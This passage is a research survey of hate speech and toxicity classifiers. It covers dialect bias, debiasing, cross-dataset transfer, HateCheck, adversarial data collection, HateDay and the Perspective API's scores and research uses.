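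Labels also vary with annotators' own views. In two online studies, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) finds that more conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate AAE as toxic. A majority vote does not cancel these differences if one view dominates the pool. Using expert annotators may not help much either. In the 2019 audit, even the classifier trained on labels by feminist and anti-racist activists flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

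The third explanation is that the two groups of tweets contain different words. In the audit, the n-word with a final "a", which Black speakers often use in a friendly way, appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. For "bitch", the shares were 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifier trained on Davidson's data put almost every tweet containing either word into one of its two abusive classes, regardless of dialect. But these two words can explain at most 3.3 percentage points of the 13.8-point difference in the share of tweets flagged. The rest must come from other words or features of the dialect.

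Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested swear words more broadly. They fine-tuned BERT on each of the two datasets and replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass".

| Training data | Label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
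| Davidson | hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta | abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta | hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words have a large effect, but more than half of the edited tweets were still flagged. Imperfect editing may explain some of these. In a sample of 50 tweets, the replacement removed every swear word and preserved the meaning in only 78%.

Harris and colleagues also looked at four kinds of AAE grammar, such as "be" for habitual actions ("he be working out"), and found little effect. The model trained on Davidson's data labeled 28.5% of all 50,000 AAE tweets offensive, compared with 27.9% of those with constructions like the habitual "be". This is only weak evidence that AAE grammar doesn't make the model more likely to label a tweet offensive, because every tweet was in AAE and probably had other features of the dialect. Harris and colleagues recommend a stronger test for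 future work, which would compare AAE sentences with standard English versions that differ only in grammar.

Whether flagging profanity counts as bias depends on how the label is defined. Under OLID's definition, any profanity makes a tweet offensive, so flagging "I saw his ass yesterday" would be correct. It becomes a problem when a platform treats "offensive" as a reason to delete the tweet or penalise its author, or when a developer uses the score to filter training text for a language model. Reclaimed slurs raise the same difficulty, because their meaning depends partly on who is speaking to whom, and the classifier is given only the words.

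### What pretraining changed

Pretraining exposes BERT and RoBERTa to many neutral sentences containing words such as "gay" and "Muslim", which might reduce bias, but fine-tuning still rewards any pattern that predicts the labels. Harris and colleagues' BERT models put 25 to 29% of AAE tweets into an abusive class. It is unclear from these figures whether BERT is more or less biased than an LSTM, because the study included no white-aligned tweets and selected its AAE tweets differently from earlier work. Sap and colleagues report that their findings held for every type of classifier they tried in preliminary experiments. This suggests that the data matters more than the architecture, though a direct test would train BERT and older models on the same comments and compare their BPSN AUCs or their false-positive rates by dialect.

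Several teams have instead tried to reduce the bias during fine-tuning. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) penalises BERT for relying on group names. The method estimates a word's importance φ(w) by hiding the word and measuring how much the score changes, averaged over different surrounding words so that the estimate does not depend on one particular sentence. It then adds these importances to the training loss for every word on a list S of group names:

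loss = cross-entropy + α Σ<sub>w ∈ S</sub> φ(w)²

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Reproducibility Report* (2021), the penalty made the model rely less on group names and more on dehumanising and abusive words. Someone still has to write the list of names. The constant also can't be too large, because hate speech is by definition about a group, so the group's name is legitimate evidence when it appears next to hostile words.

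*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) addressed the problem with more detailed labels. For each of about 20,000 posts, annotators chose between hateful, offensive and normal, named the targeted group, and marked the words that had led to their decision. Training can then teach a model to attend more to the marked words and less to a group's name where annotators left it unmarked. Mathew and colleagues found that models trained on these marked words were less biased against the targeted groups.

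Automatic methods have had less success with dialect. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues applied existing debiasing methods to a RoBERTa classifier, later known as ToxDectRoBERTa, and tested its response to swear words, identity terms and AAE. Some of these methods discard training examples that are too easy to classify from superficial cues, and others train the model alongside a simpler one that learns those cues. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such methods prevent biased behaviour only to a limited extent and that correcting the labels works better. As a demonstration, they used a language model to translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English and relabelled a tweet if its translation no longer seemed toxic.

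This result supports the view that biased labels are a large part of the problem, because a method that keeps them still trains the model to reproduce them. The relabelling can introduce errors of its own, since translation can remove a real insult along with the dialect, and the classifier that judges the translation makes mistakes.

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that unreliable labels also make bias harder to measure. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model that disagreed with HateXplain's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed those posts and judged the label doubtful in 335 of them, or 17% of the whole test set. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, so they would have missed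 wrong labels that the model had reproduced. Borkan and colleagues' measures depend on reliable labels for every group, so errors like these could make a model look biased for correct predictions or hide the mistakes it shares with the annotators.

Researchers still do not routinely evaluate classifiers by group. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) tests a recurrent model for bias as well as accuracy and explanation quality. Dhara and Sheth report an overall AUC of 0.94 for RoBERTa on Civil Comments without breaking it down by group, although the dataset has identity labels for that purpose.

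## Performance on new data, functional tests and everyday posts

Researchers usually test a classifier on posts that they collected and labelled together with its training data, and most of BERT's and RoBERTa's scores on OLID, HatEval and Davidson's tweets come from such tests. A site that installs the classifier will use it on rather different posts. Researchers have since given fine-tuned encoders three harder tests. On another team's dataset, the encoders lost 18 points of macro-F1 on average. On short sentences that each check one skill, they failed basic items. On a random sample of everything people posted on Twitter in a day, they ranked tweets so imprecisely that moderators would have to read about a tenth of all tweets to catch most of the hate.

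### Training on one dataset, testing on another

The LSTM-based models of 2017 and 2018 detected only about one in eight hateful tweets when Arango and colleagues tested them on another dataset. BERT might do better because it was pretrained on far more text than any set of labelled tweets contains. In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base separately on four Twitter datasets and tested each model on held-out tweets from all four. They merged the labels into two classes, counting racism, sexism, hate speech and offensive language as abusive. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

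| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.876 | 0.530 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
| Davidson | 0.693 | 0.935 | 0.916 | 0.685 |
| Founta | 0.605 | 0.756 | 0.934 | 0.745 |
| OLID | 0.627 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.774 |

All models in a column are tested on the same tweets. Those trained on other datasets score 2 to 41 points lower than the model trained on the matching dataset, and 18 points lower on average. Differences along a row also reflect the difficulty of each test set. The OLID model, for example, scores 14 points higher on Founta's tweets than on OLID's, presumably because Founta's are easier. Yin and Zubiaga report drops of 2 to 30 points for this experiment, a narrower range than the grid shows.

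BERT seems to transfer better than its predecessors. Across many studies and model types, *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) puts the most common drop in performance on new data at 20 to 40 points. Yin and Zubiaga also cite two studies that compared several models directly. BERT and ALBERT tended to transfer best, though a support vector machine or fastText did better on some pairs of datasets. The choice of training data matters more than the choice of model. When Swamy and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset with its original labels, BERT beat an LSTM by only 2 to 5 points.

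The worst result in the grid came from testing the Waseem and Hovy model on Davidson's tweets. Its accuracy was 56%, whereas flagging every tweet would have scored about 83%, the share of those tweets that are abusive. The accuracy and macro-F1 together imply that the model caught about half of the abusive tweets and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. Swamy and colleagues' copy of the Waseem and Hovy data had only 17 racist tweets left, so the model had learned to detect little besides sexism, which helps explain why it missed many general insults.

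### Definitions, topics and search terms

Swamy and colleagues also ran their OLID model on the other datasets in full and counted how many tweets in each class it labelled offensive.

| Class, by the dataset's own labels | Called offensive |
| --- | --- |
| Founta, abusive | 97% |
| Davidson, offensive | 87% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 84% |
| Founta, hateful | 78% |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 43% |
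| Davidson, neither | 31% |
| Waseem and Hovy, neither | 20% |
| Founta, normal | 9% |

General rudeness transferred well, but sexism transferred badly. OLID contains little sexist content for a model to learn from. A search of its tweets for sexist terms from Hatebase found only 55 matches.

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner found the same pattern in a larger experiment, published in 2021, which tested BERT, ALBERT, fastText and a support vector machine on nine datasets. Yin and Zubiaga report that labels such as "toxic", "offensive" and "abusive" transferred best in that study and "hate speech" less well. Fortuna and her colleagues also trained a classifier to predict how well a model would transfer, and words missing from the model's vocabulary were among its most useful inputs. Part of the problem with "hate speech" is that its definition varies between datasets. When Fortuna, Soler and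 Wanner compared average word vectors for each class in 2020, the vector for Davidson's hate speech class was far from those for Waseem and Hovy's racism and sexism classes but fairly close to those for HatEval's hateful class and Jigsaw's "identity hate".

The search terms used to collect posts can make two datasets similar or different even when their definitions agree. Models trained on Founta's data and on OLID do well on each other's tweets, and Swamy and colleagues found about 6,600 tweets in Founta's data that match OLID's search terms. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, argue that such searches inflate published scores. If researchers search topics where they expect abuse, the topic predicts the label, and a classifier can learn to associate a harmless subject such as sport with abuse. When Wiegand and colleagues reduced this bias, scores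 on popular datasets fell a lot. The drop was largest where researchers had sampled particular topics rather than random posts, and where much of the abuse was implicit. Their cross-dataset tests with fastText, as summarized by Yin and Zubiaga, are consistent with this explanation. Models trained on three datasets (Jigsaw's, Founta's and an older collection of hostile messages) had F1 scores above 70 on one another, while most pairs involving any other dataset scored about 60 or less.

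The share of abusive posts in the training data is a more doubtful cause of good transfer. Swamy and colleagues conclude that a larger share helps, because the model trained on Davidson's data did best of the three outside models on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. But only one of their four datasets has a large share, and it also differs from the others in search terms and definitions. On OLID, the model trained on Davidson's data did worse than the one trained on Founta's, of which about a third is abusive. Wiegand and colleagues found that the least abusive datasets transferred best, and the 2021 study by Fortuna and her colleagues could not confirm any effect. Yin and Zubiaga cite Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's explanation that changing the share trades correct detections against false alarms, which overall F1 doesn't always reflect. If so, changing the share is much like changing the classification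 threshold, and whether it helps depends on the test set.

More data of the same kind may not help much either. *Hidden behind the obvious* reports that dataset size has a limited effect compared with the other factors.

### HateCheck: testing one skill at a time

A drop in F1 on new data doesn't show which posts the model gets wrong. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed the functional test from software engineering. Each test checks one ability with a set of short written cases. They drew 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 organizations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, in 11 groups, for which a clear right answer exists. They left out humour, for instance, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

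Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and 11 contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". The researchers created most cases by inserting a slur or the name of one of seven groups into templates. The groups were women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each of 3,901 cases. Röttger and colleagues then dropped 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728.

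They tested two BERT-base models fine-tuned to separate hate speech from everything else, one on Davidson's tweets and one on Founta's. They also tested two commercial services, Jigsaw's Perspective and SiftNinja, from the moderation company Two Hat. The table gives percentage accuracy on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct answer | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
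| Open expression of hatred | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implicit derogation | hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Slur used as an insult | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Profanity without hate | harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group | harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
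| Counter-speech that quotes hate | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful cases | hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Overall, the BERT models got 63% and 60% of the cases right. About 69% of the cases are hateful, so a program that labeled everything hateful would have scored higher than both. SiftNinja's high scores on harmless sentences mean little, because it labeled nearly everything harmless.

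The result on negation is the most damaging. BERT trained on Davidson's data flagged 89% of open expressions of hatred, but also 87% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Because these rates are so close, changing the threshold is unlikely to fix the problem. The training tweets probably contained too few negated threats for the model to learn the difference. The model failed in much the same way on counter-speech, in which someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Several interviewees had complained about this error. A site that used these models to delete hateful posts would also delete many replies to them.

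Both models handled profanity almost perfectly, so they had learned that a swear word alone is not hate speech. They could learn this because both training sets include plenty of swearing outside the hateful class. Slurs were harder, and accuracy depended on the word. The Davidson model labelled all 15 reclaimed uses of "bitch" as non-hateful but labelled every reclaimed use of three slurs for gay people as hateful.

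Accuracy also varied by target group. On sentences that differed only in the group they named, the Davidson model was right 35% of the time for women and 69 to 74% of the time for the other six groups. The Founta model was right 37% of the time for disabled people, 52% for women and 59 to 74% for the rest. The Davidson model probably did poorly on women because its annotators tended to label sexist tweets offensive rather than hateful, so it learned not to classify insults against women as hate speech. That would also explain why it classified every reclaimed use of "bitch" correctly.

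Altered spelling also lowers detection. The test sentences average only nine words and are not real posts, so a high score would show only that a model lacks these particular weaknesses, as Röttger and colleagues point out. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them.

### Four rounds of trying to fool RoBERTa

If the training data lacks negated threats and counter-speech, an obvious remedy is to write some. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) did this systematically in *Learning from the Worst*. They first trained RoBERTa on 11 existing datasets with 468,928 entries in total. Twenty trained annotators then wrote sentences to try to make the model misclassify them, and saw at once whether it did. After each round, the researchers trained a new model with the new sentences added to the data, and the annotators repeated the task on that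 model. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

From the second round on, half the entries were *perturbations*, existing entries that annotators changed as little as possible to reverse the label. They might negate an attack, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK", or replace the group with something like the local council. A model can't classify both versions correctly by relying on the words they share. In the third and fourth rounds, annotators also drew on real hateful posts, which they had to change substantially.

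The table shows how often each model failed on the new entries and its macro-F1 (out of 100) on held-out entries from each round. About half the held-out entries came from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

| Training data | New entries misclassified | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing datasets | 54.7% | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
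| The same plus round 1 | 34.3% | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| The same plus rounds 1 and 2 | 27.8% | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| The same plus rounds 1 to 3 | 27.7% | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 2 alone | – | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last, which scored 95% on hateful cases and 93% on harmless ones. The first model, a RoBERTa trained on nearly half a million existing examples, did no better than BERT trained on one dataset, so merging the existing data had not fixed the weakness.

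Most of the improvement on the later rounds came from the second round's data. Adding the first round's entries brought no gain on rounds 3 and 4, while the second round's raised macro-F1 by about 14 points on both. A model trained only on the second round's roughly 8,000 training entries scored within about a point of the final model on round 4. The perturbations are a plausible explanation, since the first round had none, but the second round also gave annotators a list of the model's known weaknesses. Adding the third round's data made little difference. The error rate also hardly changed, although the model may still have improved, because the annotators were getting better at fooling it.

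The HateCheck gain probably overstates the improvement, because the weaknesses on that list overlap with the ones HateCheck tests, and Vidgen is an author of both papers. Vidgen and colleagues looked for copied sentences and found 21 matches after ignoring capitals and punctuation, too few to matter much, so the similarity of ideas is the larger concern. Vidgen and colleagues also found that second-round scores fell substantially when they tested on annotators absent from the training data, a problem familiar from Arango and colleagues' work on prolific Twitter users.

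### Hate without hateful words

Some kinds of hate remained much harder to classify than others. In the fourth round, the model misclassified 18% of threats and 45% of the entries labelled "animosity", meaning implicit or subtle abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly abusive language*, define implicit abuse as abuse not conveyed by abusive words such as "scum", and argue that the design of existing datasets makes it hard for classifiers to learn. Collecting posts by searching for slurs, for example, will find little abuse that doesn't contain them. The paper proposes dividing implicit abuse into subtypes and studying each separately.

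*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) instead uses examples written by a language model, GPT-3. The researchers collected harmless and subtly hateful sentences about 13 minority groups and gave GPT-3 a few at a time to continue with new ones. The dataset has 274,186 statements, half from hateful prompts and half from harmless ones, with nearly equal numbers for each group so that a group's name would not predict the label. For about 14,000 of them, the researchers also steered GPT-3 towards sentences that HateBERT would misjudge. They count 98.2% of the statements as implicit, but only because these contain no word from a list of profanities and slurs, so a blunt statement such as "these people are disgusting" would also count as implicit.

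The ToxiGen paper further fine-tuned HateBERT and ToxDectRoBERTa on the ToxiGen dataset's statements, then measured their AUC on three sets of human-written posts and on a part of the dataset that people had checked.

| Test data | HateBERT before | after | RoBERTa before | after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
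| Vidgen and colleagues' entries | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Training on 274,000 broadly relevant examples improved the models on every set, by far the most on text from the same generator. The gain on new data was modest. At an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71 on human-written posts, a harmless post still scores higher than a hateful one about three times in ten.

Faulty labels may have held it back. Each training statement was labelled by the type of prompt that produced it, on the assumption that hateful prompts produce hateful statements. In a check of 250 statements, 68% of the ordinary statements from hateful prompts were hateful, compared with only 40% of the steered ones. Statements from harmless prompts were nearly always harmless. The models were therefore trained to classify many acceptable sentences about minorities as toxic, which is the error Hartvigsen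 and colleagues had set out to correct.

### A random day on Twitter

All the datasets above contain far more hate than ordinary conversation does, because people searched for hateful examples or wrote them to build the datasets. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead used an archive of all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

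The researchers tested the most downloaded open hate speech classifiers for each language, mostly the size of BERT-base, along with Perspective and two small generative language models. They measured *average precision*, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if hateful tweets fill the top of the model's ranking. Across all models and languages, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

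Much of that fall is due to the rarity of hate in the sample. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful posts, which is 69% for the English HateCheck and 0.7% for an average HateDay sample. The score of 87.2% is therefore about 1.3 times chance, and 9.4% is about 13 times chance, so the figures don't show that the models became nine times worse at recognizing hate. But hate is also rare on real sites, and a moderator working through the ranking would find mostly false alarms.

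The English results include the final RoBERTa model from Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds.

| Model | HateCheck | Academic datasets | HateDay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, four rounds | 98.7 | 55.3 | 4.2 ± 2.2 |
| BERTweet | 82.2 | 38.2 | 9.0 ± 3.9 |
| dehateBERT | 75.0 | 48.7 | 7.2 ± 4.4 |
| BERT, HateXplain | 74.3 | 47.2 | 2.5 ± 1.0 |
| IMSyPP model | 65.9 | 21.7 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |

The RoBERTa model was nearly perfect on HateCheck and outperformed the others on the academic data, but on the random tweets it scored lower than two models it had easily beaten. Only about 0.4% of the English tweets (about 80) were hateful, and the margins of error overlap, so its lower rank could be due to chance. Even so, the results show no sign that its advantage carried over to the random tweets.

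Conflicting definitions of hate speech probably explain some of this. Tonneau and colleagues include attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin". HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as harmless because capitalists are not a protected group. A model that learned HateCheck's rule well will miss much of what HateDay's annotators marked, since political hate was among the most common kinds in English and made up 66% of all hate in German.

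Tonneau and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch for all 12 samples by comparing how often academic datasets cover a target, such as religion or gender, with how often hateful tweets attacked it. The best model performed better on samples where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. Twelve samples are few, and they differ in other ways, such as how common hate is. Still, the result agrees with the cross-dataset experiments, where a dataset's size also mattered less than its content.

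The other main difficulty was telling hateful tweets from offensive ones, which share their vocabulary. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common, depending on the language, and on average made up about a third of the 50 highest-ranked tweets. Other false alarms were tweets that mentioned or reported hate speech without endorsing it, a weakness HateCheck had already shown. No model had precision and recall both above 50% in any sample, and performance was generally worse in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish than in the five European languages.

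### How much people would have to read

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public models are too error-prone to delete posts on their own, and ask how much work they would save human moderators. The share of all tweets that people must read is

S = recall × prevalence / precision

because recall times prevalence gives the share of tweets that are hateful and flagged, and dividing by precision adds the false alarms. Reading the top-ranked 1% of tweets would catch 20 to 40% of the hate in most samples, and reading 10% would catch 70 to 90% (only 40% in Turkish). For a million tweets at the average prevalence, with 7,000 hateful ones among them, that means:

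| Share read | Tweets read | Hateful tweets caught | Tweets read for each one caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,400 to 2,800 | 4 to 7 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 4,900 to 6,300 | 16 to 20 |

Without a classifier, people would have to read about 143 tweets to find a hateful one, so the models save a lot of work. But a tenth of a day's English tweets is 5.1 million, which would take about 14,000 hours to read at ten seconds each.

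Platforms can probably do better than this because they have private models, user reports and the history of each account. They may also care more about how many people see hateful posts than about how many exist, in which case posts that nobody reads could wait. The data cover one platform on one day, and some samples contain very few hateful tweets (31 in Kenya), so individual figures are uncertain.

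The models in this test date from August 2024 or earlier, but later work gives little reason to think that fine-tuning has closed the gap. In Edman and colleagues' 2026 experiments, even a fine-tuned model about 36 times the size of BERT-base scored well below HatEval's 2019 winner on the competition's test tweets.

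## Perspective API as classifier and research instrument, 2017 to 2026

Many websites and researchers that needed toxicity scores used Perspective, a free web service that Jigsaw has run since 2017, instead of training their own model. Other software can send a text to its API (application programming interface) and get back a score between 0 and 1. News sites use the scores to moderate comments. Researchers use them to measure toxicity in online discussions and in the training text and output of language models. Jigsaw has changed the model that produces the scores several times, sometimes without notice, and will close the service on 31 December 2026. Both are a particular problem for research, because nobody can check a finding if the same text no longer gets the same score.

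### From comment sections to 500 million requests a day

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw's first partners were The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Moderators at the Times reviewed every comment, so the newspaper could open only about 10% of its articles to comments. It hoped Perspective's scores would let it open more.

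Examples from the launch show that scores depended on tone rather than accuracy. A comment that accepted climate change but added "If you think differently you're an idiot" scored high, while "Climate changes naturally" scored low.

The early research behind Perspective used counts of words or characters. By 2021, the production models were neural networks with GloVe word vectors. Jigsaw also trained separate models on 16 million comments that New York Times moderators had accepted or rejected. One predicted whether a Times moderator would reject a comment. Rieder and Skop found other news outlets using it to promote high-quality discussion, which spread the newspaper's standards to their sites.

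Jigsaw (2021) announced in February that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. Coral, a commenting system used by many news sites, uses Perspective scores to decide which comments to hold for moderation. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the default threshold is 0.8. If a comment scores above it, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still exceeds the threshold, it stays hidden until a moderator has read it. In a controlled study with the publisher McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment after such feedback. The Portuguese publisher Cofina reported that Perspective had cut its human moderation by 60%. Jigsaw's announcement gives no error rates for either company, so it is unclear how much abuse got through or how many harmless comments were held back.

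Jigsaw advises against fully automated moderation because the models will always make some mistakes. Yet in the same announcement, it presents the gaming platform FACEIT as a success. FACEIT uses the scores to warn or ban players, and a human reviews the decision only if the player appeals.

### A transformer that reads bytes

Perspective originally used a separate model for each language. In *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), Jigsaw and Google researchers describe a single model for many languages. Its input is bytes rather than words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Unaccented English letters and digits take one byte each, so writing "idiot" as "id1ot" changes one byte out of five, whereas in BERT a single wrong character can change every piece of a word.

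The model learns for itself how to group the bytes. It gives each byte a vector, then considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. If a text begins with "idiot", the second "i" belongs to the blocks *i*, *io*, *idi* and *idio*. A small learned layer gives each block a score, and softmax turns the four scores into weights P. The new vector for position *i* is the weighted sum

x̂<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>b</sub> P<sub>b,i</sub> X<sub>b,i</sub>

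where X<sub>b,i</sub> is the vector of the block of size *b* that contains position *i*. The model then averages neighbouring positions in pairs. This halves the length, so 512 bytes become 256 positions and self-attention has a quarter as many pairs to compute.

A standard transformer encoder processes the result. Lees and colleagues pretrained the model on equal parts general web text and a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages, some of which clients had sent to Perspective for scoring. They hid 15% of each text in runs averaging 20 bytes and trained a decoder to fill in the missing parts. They then replaced the decoder with an output layer for toxicity and fine-tuned the model on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English.

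They tested it on 1.3 million comments derived from Perspective's traffic and on the test set of Jigsaw's 2020 Kaggle competition, which covered six languages other than English. The table gives AUC.

| Model | Parameters | Traffic, English | Traffic, average of 12 languages | Kaggle 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective before the change | not reported | 0.974 | – | 0.877 (without Turkish) |
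| Multilingual BERT, pretrained on comments | 235 million | 0.982 | 0.840 | 0.910 |
| mT5-base, a general multilingual model | 278 million | 0.973 | 0.906 | 0.924 |
| Byte model, small | 102 million | 0.977 | 0.910 | 0.919 |
| Byte model, large | 268 million | 0.977 | 0.919 | 0.937 |

The large byte model had the best average, but BERT was better on English. The byte model's average lead over mT5-base, which uses word pieces, was only 0.013, so much of its gain over BERT may come from something other than byte-level input. The Kaggle winner scored 0.954 with a combination of models that Lees and colleagues estimate has more than five billion parameters, too many for a service that has to respond quickly.

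The advantage of bytes was clearer on disguised text. Lees and colleagues replaced letters in English comments with lookalikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". The small byte model did no better than the others on unaltered comments but outperformed them all at every replacement rate tested. All the models got worse as more letters changed.

The large model also did well on HatEval's test tweets, with a macro-F1 of 0.551, although it was not trained on HatEval data. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on HatEval averaged 0.523. But mT5-base scored 0.577 after fine-tuning on Jigsaw's comments, which suggests that the large, varied training set mattered more here than the model's design.

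Some bias remained, since the BPSN AUC for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" was 0.5 or lower, no better than chance. Jigsaw launched the large model on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages. English and the other existing languages kept their old models, and Lees and colleagues planned to move them to the new one later.

### What a score of 0.7 means

In an example from Perspective's documentation, quoted in a GitHub discussion, "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, meaning that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, first posted in April 2026, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues dispute this interpretation. They write that, according to Jigsaw's technical documentation, the company normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. A score therefore reflects the model's confidence for a text drawn from such a mixture,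 not how severe a comment is, how many people would object to it, or how common toxicity is on the site it came from.

The even split matters because real discussions contain far less abuse. Suppose that the scores were perfectly accurate probabilities on the balanced dataset. On a site where a share π of comments is toxic, and the comments are otherwise similar, a comment with score *s* would be toxic with probability

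p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

| Score | Half of comments toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

A comment that scores exactly 0.7 would probably be harmless on either of the two more realistic sites. The comments' ranking stays the same, so a moderator still benefits from starting with the highest scores.

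Most studies need a binary label, so they count every text that scores above a threshold, such as 0.7, as toxic. Others use 0.5 or 0.8, and Hartmann and colleagues found that papers often do not report their threshold. The choice can change the result a great deal. In one collection of about 99,000 web sentences scored in 2023, 25% scored at least 0.5, but only 5% scored at least 0.75.

The labels behind the scores also follow a looser definition than the published one, which requires a toxic comment to be both rude *and* likely to drive someone away. The instructions to annotators, which Rieder and Skop quote, let them label a comment toxic if it was rude *or* "otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave.

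### How 241 papers used it

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers and followed some citations, and found 241 papers that used or examined Perspective.

| Main use | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline for comparison with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 |
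| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

One researcher sorted the papers by hand. Labels from a language model, used as a check, matched the researcher's on type of use in 80% of cases, so the totals are probably about right, but individual categories could be off by several papers.

In 140 of the papers (the second, third and fourth rows), Perspective was the measuring instrument, so its errors become part of the findings, whereas a paper that uses it as a baseline reports them as errors. Some studies used the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which the score's F1 for incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. This shows that the score is a bad substitute for a measure of incivility, but it is poor evidence about how well Perspective detects toxicity, because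 the human labels were for incivility.

### Filtering and grading language models

The usual test of a language model's toxicity comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Researchers give the model the first half of a sentence, let it write 25 continuations, and send them all to Perspective. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all N prompts:

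EMT = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> max(s<sub>i,1</sub>, …, s<sub>i,25</sub>)

A second measure, *toxicity probability*, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

Both measures are meant to capture the worst a model is likely to produce, so they are also sensitive to false alarms. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, each independently, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>25</sup>, or 22%. Continuations of the same prompt resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still well above 1%.

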